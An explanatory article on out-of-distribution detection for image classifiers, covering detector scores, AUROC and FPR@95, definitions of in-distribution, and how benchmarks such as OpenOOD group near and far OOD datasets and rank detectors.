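# Near and far out-of-distribution benchmarks, and how to check that a dataset is in-distribution

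## What a detection benchmark compares and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of its ten labels to any image, even a page of text or a chest X-ray, and often with high confidence. A detector used alongside the classifier gives each input a number, called the detector score. Inputs that score above a chosen threshold are treated as in-distribution (ID), and the rest go to a person or get no prediction. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier, which should reject a user's selfie instead of labelling it as a dish.

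The "distribution" in "out-of-distribution" is the population of possible images and labels from which the training data were sampled. Nobody can write this reference distribution down, and researchers have only samples from it. They therefore test detectors on whole datasets, treating one as in-distribution and others as out-of-distribution. The resulting score depends on the choice of datasets as much as on the detector.

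### Two detector scores

The simplest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. A classifier computes a number $z_c(x)$ for each class $c$, the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, and the score is the largest of them:

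$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c\, p(y=c\mid x),\qquad p(y=c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}.$$

The score is the probability the classifier gives its predicted class, so computing it takes one run of the classifier. Only the ranking matters, since the probability itself can be very misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its predictions had an average probability of 91%. Even so, a real digit scored higher than a noise image about 90% of the time.

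Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take their score from one step earlier in the network: the feature vector $f(x)$ in the last layer before the class outputs. They compute the mean feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of each class over the training images, and a single covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

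$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\max_c\; -\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives a deviation from the class mean more weight in directions where the training features vary less.

Neither formula directly measures whether an image comes from a different distribution. MSP is low when the classifier spreads its probability across known classes, and the Mahalanobis score is low when the features are unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this mismatch has no easy fix, because a classifier of cats and dogs may assign high confidence to an airplane if it shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

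### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of a training set, an ID test set that played no part in training, and one or more OOD test sets. A few image collections fill most of these roles:

- **CIFAR-10**: small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- **CIFAR-100**: the same numbers of images in 100 classes, taken like CIFAR-10 from a larger collection called Tiny Images.
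- **Tiny ImageNet**: a 200-class subset of ImageNet at reduced size, with 10,000 test images.
- **SVHN**: Street View House Numbers, photographs of digits on buildings, with 26,032 test images.
- **ImageNet-1k**: about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual large-scale choice.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark suite covering about 40 detection methods. For its CIFAR-10 benchmark, the researchers train a classifier on the 50,000 training images, set aside 1,000 test images for tuning and keep the other 9,000 as the ID test set. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are the near-OOD sets, and SVHN and three other datasets are the far-OOD sets. The detector scores each test image without being given its source, and the evaluation measures how well the scores separate the ID images from each OOD set. Whether a dataset is OOD depends on the training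 data, so CIFAR-10 is an OOD set in the CIFAR-100 benchmark.

### AUROC and FPR@95 on ten scores

Suppose a detector gives these scores to five ID and five OOD images (the numbers are invented):

| Set | Detector scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.62 |
| OOD | 0.95, 0.71, 0.58, 0.45, 0.40 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. The five ID and five OOD images form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The OOD image at 0.95 scores below two ID images, the one at 0.71 scores below four, and the remaining three score below all five. The ID image therefore scores higher in 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. A perfect ranking would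 give 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the highest threshold that still accepts at least 95% of the ID inputs. Lower is better. With five ID images, at least 95% means all five, so the threshold is the lowest ID score, 0.62. Two of the five OOD images score above it, at 0.95 and 0.71, so the FPR@95 is 2/5, or 40%.

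A few odd ID images can change the FPR@95 much more than the AUROC. If the lowest ID score were 0.42 instead of 0.62, the AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.76, but the FPR@95 would double to 80%, because the threshold depends on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. A detector with a high AUROC can also still accept many OOD inputs at the 95% setting. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.9% for MSP, yet it accepted about 68% of the SVHN images at that setting. The plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 93.9% and accepted 45%. Mahalanobis does not lead in every comparison, though. Zhang and colleagues report average AUROCs of 90.7% for MSP and 89.7% for Mahalanobis over their four far-OOD sets, which include SVHN, and this gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

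FPR@95 values are comparable across papers only if the papers treat the same side as "positive". *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the suite, treats ID inputs as positive when defining AUROC, which matches the definition above, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Version 1.5 treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, catching all five OOD images means rejecting everything up to 0.95. This wrongly flags three of the five ID images, giving an FPR@95 of 60%, compared with 40% under the other convention. The AUROC is the same under both conventions.

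Both measures also leave out how common OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If one in 10,000 images is OOD and a system's threshold rejects 5% of in-distribution images, the system raises about 500 false alarms for each OOD image, however high its AUROC is.

### When a chance score is the right answer

If the "OOD" set is actually a fresh sample from the reference distribution, its scores have the same distribution as the ID scores, because the detector applies one fixed formula to every image. A randomly chosen ID image is then equally likely to score higher or lower than a randomly chosen "OOD" image, so the expected AUROC is 0.5. A threshold that accepts 95% of the reference distribution also accepts, on average, 95% of any new sample from it, so the expected FPR@95 is 95%. These figures would mean complete failure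 in an ordinary benchmark, but a sound detector should produce them here because the two sets come from the same distribution.

Finite samples make these scores somewhat inexact. If the threshold accepts $k$ out of $n$ ID test images, a new image from the same distribution passes with probability $k/(n+1)$. That is 94.99% for 9,500 out of 10,000, but only 83% for five out of five. If two samples of sizes $m$ and $n$ come from one distribution and there are no ties, their AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(m+n+1)/(12mn)}$. For two sets of 10,000 images this is about 0.004, so an AUROC of 0.52 would be hard to attribute to chance. For two sets of five it is 0.19, so the worked example's 0.84 is less than two standard deviations from 0.5.

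The comparison has to use the held-out ID test set, so that the classifier was trained on neither set of images. A classifier tends to be more confident on its training images than on new ones, so comparing training images with a fresh sample can give an AUROC above 0.5 even when both come from the same distribution.

An AUROC near 0.5 can mean that the two distributions are identical, or that the detector misses the difference between them. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the OOD set. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped in its feature space. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports a similar drop to around 0.5 for detectors that rely on the training distribution, when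 ID and OOD images undergo the same change of conditions, such as a change in the weather. An AUROC well away from 0.5, measured on large samples with a held-out ID set, is more informative because it indicates that the two sets differ in something the score detects.

### The same distribution or the same classes

Datasets can differ from the reference distribution in two ways. Semantic shift is a change in what the inputs show, usually because new classes appear. Covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look while the classes stay the same, so the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the labelling rule $p(y\mid x)$ does not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes. It illustrates semantic shift with a vision system given an image of a bicycle, a category it has no label for, and covariate shift with one that has to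 recognise familiar categories at night. Many OOD datasets combine the two shifts. For example, SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both its classes and its overall appearance.

The literature uses "in-distribution" (ID) in two senses, and whether covariate shift alone makes an input OOD depends on which is meant. In the strict sense, ID data come from the reference distribution itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel posed the problem this way in 2016, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) still counts test data as OOD whenever their joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data. In the loose sense, ID data belong to one of the training classes, whatever their source. The survey by Yang and colleagues found that most work on OOD detection had adopted the loose sense.

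Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has practically none, which fits neither sense exactly. Under this definition, a car is OOD for a collection of labelled animals. A dataset with the same kinds of picture in different proportions, such as more cats and fewer trucks, would not be OOD, but it would not be a sample from the reference distribution either.

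A CIFAR-10 classifier might be given a new photograph of a cat from a source other than CIFAR-10. In the loose sense the photograph is ID, so the detector makes an error if it flags it. In the strict sense, pictures from the new source are OOD if they differ systematically from CIFAR-10's in camera, framing or breed, and a detector is then correct to rank them below CIFAR-10 cats. A single picture may not be enough to tell, because it could have come from either source. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) includes this case in its benchmark. It takes 10,000 test images from ImageNet to match the ten CIFAR-10 classes, including tabby, Persian and Siamese cats for "cat", and counts all of them as ID.

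The same paper shows how much this choice can change a result. It tests a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using notMNIST, which consists of printed characters, as an OOD set. With only MNIST test images on the ID side, MSP had an AUROC of 88.8%. The AUROC fell to 32.5% when digits from SVHN and from USPS, another digit collection, were added to the ID side. That is worse than chance, meaning that MSP mostly ranked the printed characters as more in-distribution than the digits. SVHN is a standard far-OOD set for CIFAR-10, but it counts as ID here because it has the same classes as MNIST.

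Researchers still disagree about whether a change of style makes an image OOD. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses ImageNet-R, which contains images of ImageNet classes in changed styles, as an OOD set. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts ImageNet-R as ID in one of its tests, where the detectors' AUROC ranges from about 50% to 80%. Separating ImageNet-R from ordinary ImageNet photographs therefore raises a detector's score in the first setting and lowers it in the second.

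Both readings are defensible. Zhang and colleagues prefer the loose one, arguing that a person would still call a blurry dog a dog, and that a detector which rejects such pictures wastes the classifier's ability to generalise. Their results also give some support to the strict reading. When they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the original classes to the ImageNet-1k test set, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.2% to 54.4%, so it misclassified many of the images that a strict detector would have flagged. In medicine, caution may matter more than coverage. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained skin-lesion classifiers on clean images and counted pictures with ink marks as OOD, although the lesions belonged to the same two classes, benign and malignant.

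The loose sense of "in-distribution" is too weak for a dataset offered as a further sample from the reference distribution, as the synthetic CIFAR-5M might be for CIFAR-10. Every image in the enlarged ImageNet test set had a valid class, but accuracy still fell by 22 points.

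## Choosing near and far comparison datasets

Any dataset outside the reference distribution could serve as an OOD test set. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the choice subjective. They separate near-OOD data, which resemble the in-distribution data, from far-OOD data, which are unrelated to them. In their example, a medical system will often encounter patients with unusual combinations of diseases (near-OOD) and less often a completely broken sensor (far-OOD). A detector tested only on far-OOD sets could score well and still miss most of the unfamiliar cases it encounters in use.

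Calling a dataset near or far requires a standard for how closely it resembles the in-distribution data. Researchers have judged this by looking at the images, checking how well detectors perform, and computing a distance. The same dataset can be near by one standard and far by another.

### Grouping by content

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues counted a dataset as near if it differed from the ID data only by semantic shift, and as far if it also had an obvious covariate shift. Whether a dataset is near or far therefore depends on the ID dataset. When MNIST digits are the ID set, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST are near because they have a similar background style, and CIFAR-10 photographs are far.

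Zhang and colleagues also used content for the two CIFAR benchmarks in version 1.5, but not for ImageNet-1k. Their groups are:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

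Textures contains images of surface patterns, Places365 contains scenes, and iNaturalist contains natural species. OpenImage-O comes from the Open Images collection. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset related to ImageNet-1k. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images.

Zhang and colleagues class the near sets for CIFAR-10 as near because they also show specific objects, such as bottles and apples. The far sets show digits, patterns or scenes, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level image statistics. Zhang and colleagues also included a dataset from the same source as the ID data in every near group. For CIFAR-10, this is CIFAR-100. Both come from Tiny Images, so a detector can gain little from differences in how the pictures were collected and shrunk. They left out LSUN-R and TIN-R, two altered datasets common in earlier papers, because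 obvious artifacts made detection trivial.

Designers can apply a content rule before anyone trains a detector, and readers can check the result by looking at the pictures. However, the rule gives one label to a whole dataset. For example, CIFAR-100 contains both leopards, which look somewhat like CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, and oak trees, which don't look like anything in CIFAR-10.

### Grouping by difficulty

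ImageNet-1k has 1,000 varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which new categories would be near to them and which far. Instead, they put the datasets on which detectors did poorly in the near group and the easier ones in the far group. MSP, for example, has an average AUROC of 76.0% on the near group and 85.2% on the far group.

This grouping is useful for deciding where detectors still need work, but it can't explain why they do poorly on some datasets. For ImageNet-1k, data counts as near-OOD because detectors do poorly on it, so it is circular to conclude that detectors do worse on near-OOD data. That claim can be tested on the CIFAR benchmarks, which group datasets by content, and there it sometimes fails. On CIFAR-100, MSP scores 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group. Labels based on difficulty can also go out of date, because a better detector might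 do well on the same NINCO images.

The ImageNet grouping carries some information beyond the definition. Every method that Zhang and colleagues ran on ImageNet-1k had a lower average AUROC on the near group than on the far group, so the difference in difficulty doesn't come from the quirks of one detector.

OpenImage-O has been labeled both near-OOD and far-OOD for ImageNet. In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues put OpenImage-O and iNaturalist in the near group, and only Textures, MNIST and SVHN in the far group. Version 1.5 moved OpenImage-O and iNaturalist to the far group. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) treats iNaturalist as far, and OpenImage-O and NINCO as near. Near-OOD averages for ImageNet are therefore comparable between papers only if the papers use the same near-OOD datasets.

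Datasets can rank differently by content than by difficulty. MNIST's white digits on a black background have little in common with the photographs in CIFAR-100, so MNIST is far by content. But *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2022) reports that, for an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.656 against MNIST and 0.731 against CIFAR-10, which would make MNIST the nearer of the two by difficulty.

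### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues proposed the confusion log probability (CLP) as a measure of the distance between datasets because they were dissatisfied with two earlier measures. One, called openness, compares the number of classes in training and testing but ignores what the classes look like. The other compares raw pixel values, which can only identify nearly identical images.

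CLP measures how easily a classifier that has seen both datasets mistakes OOD images for ID ones. The calculation has four steps:

1. Merge the two labelled training sets and keep every class separate. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together give 110 classes.
2. Train several classifiers on the merged set. Winkens and colleagues used five ResNet-34 networks.
3. For each held-out OOD image $x$, average the probability that the $N$ networks give to each class $k$.
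4. Add up the probabilities of the ID classes $C_{\text{in}}$, average the sums over the OOD test images $D$, and take the logarithm.

In symbols,

$$c_k(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j(y=k\mid x),\qquad \text{CLP}(D)=\log\Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{k\in C_{\text{in}}}c_k(x)\Big).$$

A value closer to zero means more confusion, and so a nearer dataset. The set $D$ can be a whole dataset or a single class. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, leopards have a CLP of −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. If the logarithm is natural, the networks assign about 14.5% of their probability to CIFAR-10 classes for leopard images and 0.5% for oak tree images.

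By the same calculation, CIFAR-100's classes vary too much in their distance from CIFAR-10 for a single label of "near" or "far". They range from −7.4 to −0.8, or from about 0.06% to 45% of the probability, and Winkens and colleagues call the pair "near and far". SVHN's classes all lie between −12.1 and −7.6, so all of them are far.

CLP also depends on which dataset is the ID set, because it measures how readily OOD images are mistaken for ID images, not the reverse. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the CIFAR-10 classes have CLPs between −4.5 and −2.6, and Winkens and colleagues label this pair simply "near". This is plausibly because every CIFAR-10 class has a related class in CIFAR-100, while many CIFAR-100 classes have none in CIFAR-10.

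The number of training images per class can also affect the result. If the "OOD" set were a fresh sample of the ID classes under new labels, the classifiers could not distinguish an old "cat" from a new "cat". With equal numbers of training images, they would give each label half the probability, and the CLP would be log(1/2), or about −0.69, instead of zero. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, so a network that cannot distinguish a CIFAR-10 truck from a CIFAR-100 pickup truck would tend to favour "truck" by ten to one, unless the training corrects for the imbalance. This imbalance may partly explain some of the highest CLP values for CIFAR-100.

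Unlike a difficulty grouping, CLP does not use the scores of the detectors under test. But it requires labels for the OOD data and a new set of networks for every pair of datasets, and the user must still choose the cut-off between near and far. Keshtmand and colleagues set theirs by hand at −6.5. They used three smaller networks and a variant of the formula that gives a separate value for each ID class. Their labels for the CIFAR pairs were the opposite way round. CIFAR-100 is near to CIFAR-10, with values from −4.80 to −3.53, while CIFAR-10 is "near and far" for CIFAR-100, with values from −7.74 to −4.94.

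The change of formula probably explains much of the reversal. Winkens and colleagues add up the probability of all the ID classes and report the range over OOD classes. Keshtmand and colleagues pool the OOD images and report the range over ID classes. With 100 ID classes instead of ten, the same total probability is spread over ten times as many classes, which lowers a typical value by log 10, or about 2.3. A fixed cut-off then makes datasets look farther away just because the ID set has more classes. Even the standard far pair, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, has a range of −7.25 to −6.27, which crosses the −6.5 cut-off, although the paper treats the pair as far.

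### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) needs no labels and no new training. Researchers mainly use it to judge how closely the output of an image generator resembles real photographs, but it can compare any two sets of images. Each image goes through Inception, a network already trained on ImageNet, which turns it into 2,048 features. If the two sets have mean feature vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

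$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The first term compares the average features, and the second compares how the features vary individually and together. With one feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

A low FID cannot establish that two datasets share a distribution, because FID compares only the means and covariances of their image features. The formula gives the exact squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions, but real image features are not Gaussian and can differ in other ways. For example, if a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one dataset and follows a standard normal distribution in the other, both have mean 0 and variance 1. The FID is therefore zero even though the distributions are different.

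Small samples, by contrast, tend to make FID too high. If two samples of $m$ and $n$ images come from the same distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the first term should be zero, but its expected value is $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)(1/m+1/n)$ because the sample means differ by chance. The covariance term adds to the error, since 2,048 features have about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances to estimate. A comparison of two OOD sets should therefore use the same number of images from each. The FID between two random samples of the ID data, also of that size, gives a baseline for "no difference". These steps do not remove the bias completely, because the error also depends on how varied each dataset is.

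FID combines changes in content and appearance into one number, so a high value could come from new classes, blur, or both.

### Generating near and shifted images

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues separate differences in appearance from differences in meaning. They define near-OOD images as ones that look like the training data but mean something different. "Shifted" images look different but keep the meaning, and far-OOD images differ in both respects. They trained image generators to produce near and shifted versions of a given dataset instead of searching for datasets that fit the definitions.

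The training needs a number for each kind of similarity. For visual similarity, they compare the internal activations that two images produce in a pretrained network, a measure called LPIPS. For similarity of meaning, they use the disagreement among $T$ classifiers trained on the ID data:

$$I(x)=H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y\mid x)\Big]-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\big[p_t(y\mid x)\big],$$

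where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If one classifier is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a truck, their average is an even split, and $I$ is log 2, or about 0.69. If both are evenly split between cat and truck, they agree, and $I$ is zero. High disagreement serves as a sign that the image belongs to none of the known classes.

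The near-OOD generator learns to make images that look similar to the training set but cause high disagreement. The shifted-image generator starts from real ID images and learns to change their appearance while keeping disagreement low. For the CIFAR-10 versions, Mukhoti and colleagues kept only near-OOD images with a disagreement between 0.2 and 0.6, to exclude images that might be ID or were too dissimilar.

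They then checked the CIFAR-10 versions with tools not used in the training. A second ensemble of six classifiers broadly gave the shifted images their original labels, but its predictions for the near-OOD images were mostly wrong. The near-OOD images had a much lower FID from the CIFAR-10 training set than SVHN, and a slightly lower FID than CIFAR-100. The shifted images had a high FID, though some standard image corruptions produced a higher one.

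The FID check is stronger, since the second ensemble used the same six network designs as the first and could make the same mistakes. The near-OOD images are also unusual examples of "near". Those made from ImageNet contain jumbled patches of the original classes and show no recognisable object. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that an OOD test image need not show a real thing, and they found that models broadly kept the same ranking on generated and ordinary test sets. Still, a wildlife camera is more likely to photograph an unfamiliar animal than to produce an image of jumbled patches from familiar ones. The upper limit on disagreement also makes the test harder for ensembles of classifiers, because it removes images they would easily detect as OOD.

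### Whether appearance should count

*Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) questions the use of unrelated datasets as OOD sets. Images vary in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the task. A detector should flag a new kind of object, but it has no reason to flag a different camera or different image compression, which a good classifier should handle. Images from another dataset also differ in how they were collected, so a rising benchmark score may only mean that detectors have become better at recognising those differences. In support, the paper reports that very trivial baselines do reasonably well on the usual benchmarks.

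What counts as semantic depends on the task. Their example is a picture of a kitchen with a bed in the middle, which is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes. A system that recognises objects should just recognise the bed, and lower confidence because of the strange setting would be a form of bias.

Ahmed and Courville propose holding out classes from a single dataset instead, so that the ID and OOD images share a source. A researcher trains a classifier on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tests whether the detector flags the tenth, then repeats this for each class to reduce the influence of any one split. For harder tests, they propose small groups of similar ImageNet classes, including 12 hound breeds, nine snakes and six spiders. For example, a detector might have to flag a black widow after the classifier has trained on the other five spiders.

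Zhang and colleagues accept the aim but object to the smaller scale. Related work often splits CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes, which makes the problem much simpler than most real ones. They prefer to keep all of CIFAR-10 as the ID set and use CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source, as a near-OOD set.

Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023) apply the semantic view to detectors in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*. They run detection on semantic information extracted from the training data and report fewer false alarms on MNIST and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

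Full-spectrum benchmarks apply the same principle to the ID side. Holding out classes removes differences of appearance from the test. A full-spectrum benchmark deliberately includes them, but counts changed images of known classes as ID, so a detector that reacts to appearance loses points. The changed images that Zhang and colleagues added to the ImageNet-1k test set come from three collections:

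- **ImageNet-C**: 10,000 images sampled across 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity.
- **ImageNet-R**: images of 200 ImageNet classes in other styles.
- **ImageNet-V2**: newly collected images of all 1,000 classes.

The OOD sets stayed the same, so any change in score came from the ID data. On the near-OOD sets, the AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, and MSP dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which groups the classes into broader categories, fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

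Zhang and colleagues defend the loose sense of "in-distribution" by arguing that a detector should not reject images that the classifier can still recognise, and the same argument supports this setting. However, a purely semantic definition works poorly for the broken sensor that Winkens and colleagues mention, because the system should raise an alarm even if the scene is familiar.

### Benchmarks with more than two grades

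*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) divides OOD images into near and far sets for object detection, where a model draws a box around each object and labels it. The main ID dataset is Pascal-VOC, which has 20 object categories, and the OOD images come from COCO and Open Images. The researchers listed OOD categories that resemble ID categories, such as laptops (similar to televisions), foxes (dogs), leopards (cats), zebras (horses) and beds (couches). They put images containing a listed category in the near sets and the rest in the far sets, then checked them manually. Each of the four sets has between 908 and 1,179 images.

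The third grade, "farther", applies to the OOD images for another ID dataset, the driving collection BDD100k. Montoya and colleagues compared the datasets using CLIP, a network that represents images as vectors, and found BDD100k less similar to its OOD images than Pascal-VOC was to its own. They chose the label after considering these similarities and the detection results. "Farther" is therefore based on measured distance and difficulty, and on a different ID dataset, whereas near and far are distinguished by content.

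Their results suggest that far objects are not always easier than near ones. The models were less likely to mistake far and farther objects for known objects, but more likely to overlook them. AUROC doesn't measure how often objects are overlooked because it only covers the boxes that a model draws. In the earlier benchmark that Montoya and colleagues revised, a standard model trained on BDD100k drew no box in 59% of the Open Images pictures.

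Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, control the images from the start. They photographed objects falling through an industrial sorting machine and collected more than 3.1 million images, with 387 classes of food and 57 of other materials. Four classification tasks use different food classes as ID:

| Task | ID classes | Near-OOD classes |
|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 380 |
| Wheat | 12 | 375 |
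| Kernels | 29 | 358 |
| Food-grade | 324 | 63 |

The two numbers in each row add up to 387, so "near" appears to mean every food class outside the task. For the wheat task, that would cover sweets and snacks as well as close relatives such as rye and barley. All four tasks share the same far-OOD set of 51 non-food classes, including glass and stones. An "extreme" set adds about 102,000 images from outside collections such as ImageNet and Places365, and a synthetic set adds 12,500 generated images.

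All the near and far images come from the same machine, with the same lighting and blue background, so an image of glass differs from an image of wheat only in the object shown. The first OpenOOD requires far-OOD data to also have an obvious covariate shift, so the glass and stones would count as near-OOD under its rule.

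## Why near and far scores differ

Detectors usually score higher on far-OOD sets than on near-OOD sets, but the size of the gap varies between detectors, and sometimes the near-OOD score is higher. The CIFAR-10 benchmark of OpenOOD v1.5 makes the gap easy to measure because it tests every detector on the same ID test images, two near sets and four far sets.

### The same detectors on both groups

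Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, compare 35 detectors in this setting. The table shows ten of them, with percentages averaged over three training runs:

| Detector | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near FPR@95 | Far FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 60.4 | 73.9 | 92.3 | 61.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 48.2 | 31.7 |
| G-ODIN | 89.1 | 95.5 | 45.5 | 21.5 |
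| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 38.9 | 25.4 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 34.0 | 24.3 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 29.3 | 13.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| RankOOD (2025) | 90.2 | 93.2 | 31.7 | 21.0 |
| CRAFT (2025) | 91.1 | 93.9 | 31.9 | 19.4 |

MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network instead of only the last. KNN uses the distance from an image's features to those of its nearest training images. G-ODIN and LogitNorm change the classifier's training. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes on an added set of OOD images. RankOOD and CRAFT use the classifier's ranking of all ten classes, which is more regular for ID images.

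The FPR@95 figures for older methods appear to come from OpenOOD v1.5, which treats OOD images as positive, whereas Denipitiyage and colleagues define the measure with in-distribution images as positive. If the figures use OpenOOD's definition, MSP would have to flag about 48% of the CIFAR-10 test images to catch 95% of the near-OOD images.

All ten detectors do better on the far group. LogitNorm, from 2022, beats the two newest detectors, RankOOD and CRAFT, in every column. But RankOOD has the highest near-OOD AUROC of all the methods compared, 85.3%, when the ID set is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Recent gains have been small, since the detector in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) improves the average AUROC over earlier methods by 1.63%.

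The averages also hide large differences within each group. On MNIST, MDSEns has an AUROC of 99.2% and an FPR@95 of 1.3%, so it would look like an excellent detector if MNIST were the only test. On the other far sets, its AUROC is 77.4% for Textures, 66.6% for SVHN and 52.5% for Places365. The Places365 score is close to chance and lower than its score on either near set.

Outlier exposure has the highest near-OOD average, mainly because of its 99.1% AUROC on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 90.5%, while LogitNorm reaches 91.0% without any OOD training images. Zhang and colleagues point out that the OOD images used in training resemble Tiny ImageNet, although the two share no classes. The method therefore helps most when the developer can guess what the OOD images will look like.

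### How rankings change

A detector can rank very differently on near and far sets. Of the 35 methods, G-ODIN ranks third by AUROC on the far sets for CIFAR-10 but twelfth on the near sets. MCD, which relies on disagreement between classifiers, drops from fourth on the near sets to eighteenth on the far sets, largely because it does poorly on MNIST. Many of the methods in between have similar scores, so a difference of one or two places means little.

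On ImageNet-1k, a method can beat the simplest baseline, MSP, on the far-OOD sets and lose to it on the near-OOD sets. ViM, which combines features with class outputs, has an AUROC of 92.7% on the far sets, compared with 85.2% for MSP. On the near sets, ViM scores 72.1% and MSP scores 76.0%.

Changing the ID dataset can have an even larger effect. Among post-hoc methods, which work on an already trained classifier, ASH has the highest scores on ImageNet-1k, with 78.2% on near sets and 95.7% on far sets. ASH removes most of a network's activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest. On CIFAR-10, it scores 75.3% on near sets and 78.5% on far sets, more than 12 points below MSP on each. KNN, by contrast, is the best post-hoc method on the CIFAR-10 near sets but scores about five points below MSP on the ImageNet-1k near sets.

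Rankings also depend on the network's architecture. Zhang and colleagues ran several post-hoc methods on a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and on two transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. ASH and ReAct performed best on the ResNet but much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis improved. The transformers classified ImageNet images more accurately (about 81% compared with 76%) but were not clearly better at OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc methods suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them on such networks.

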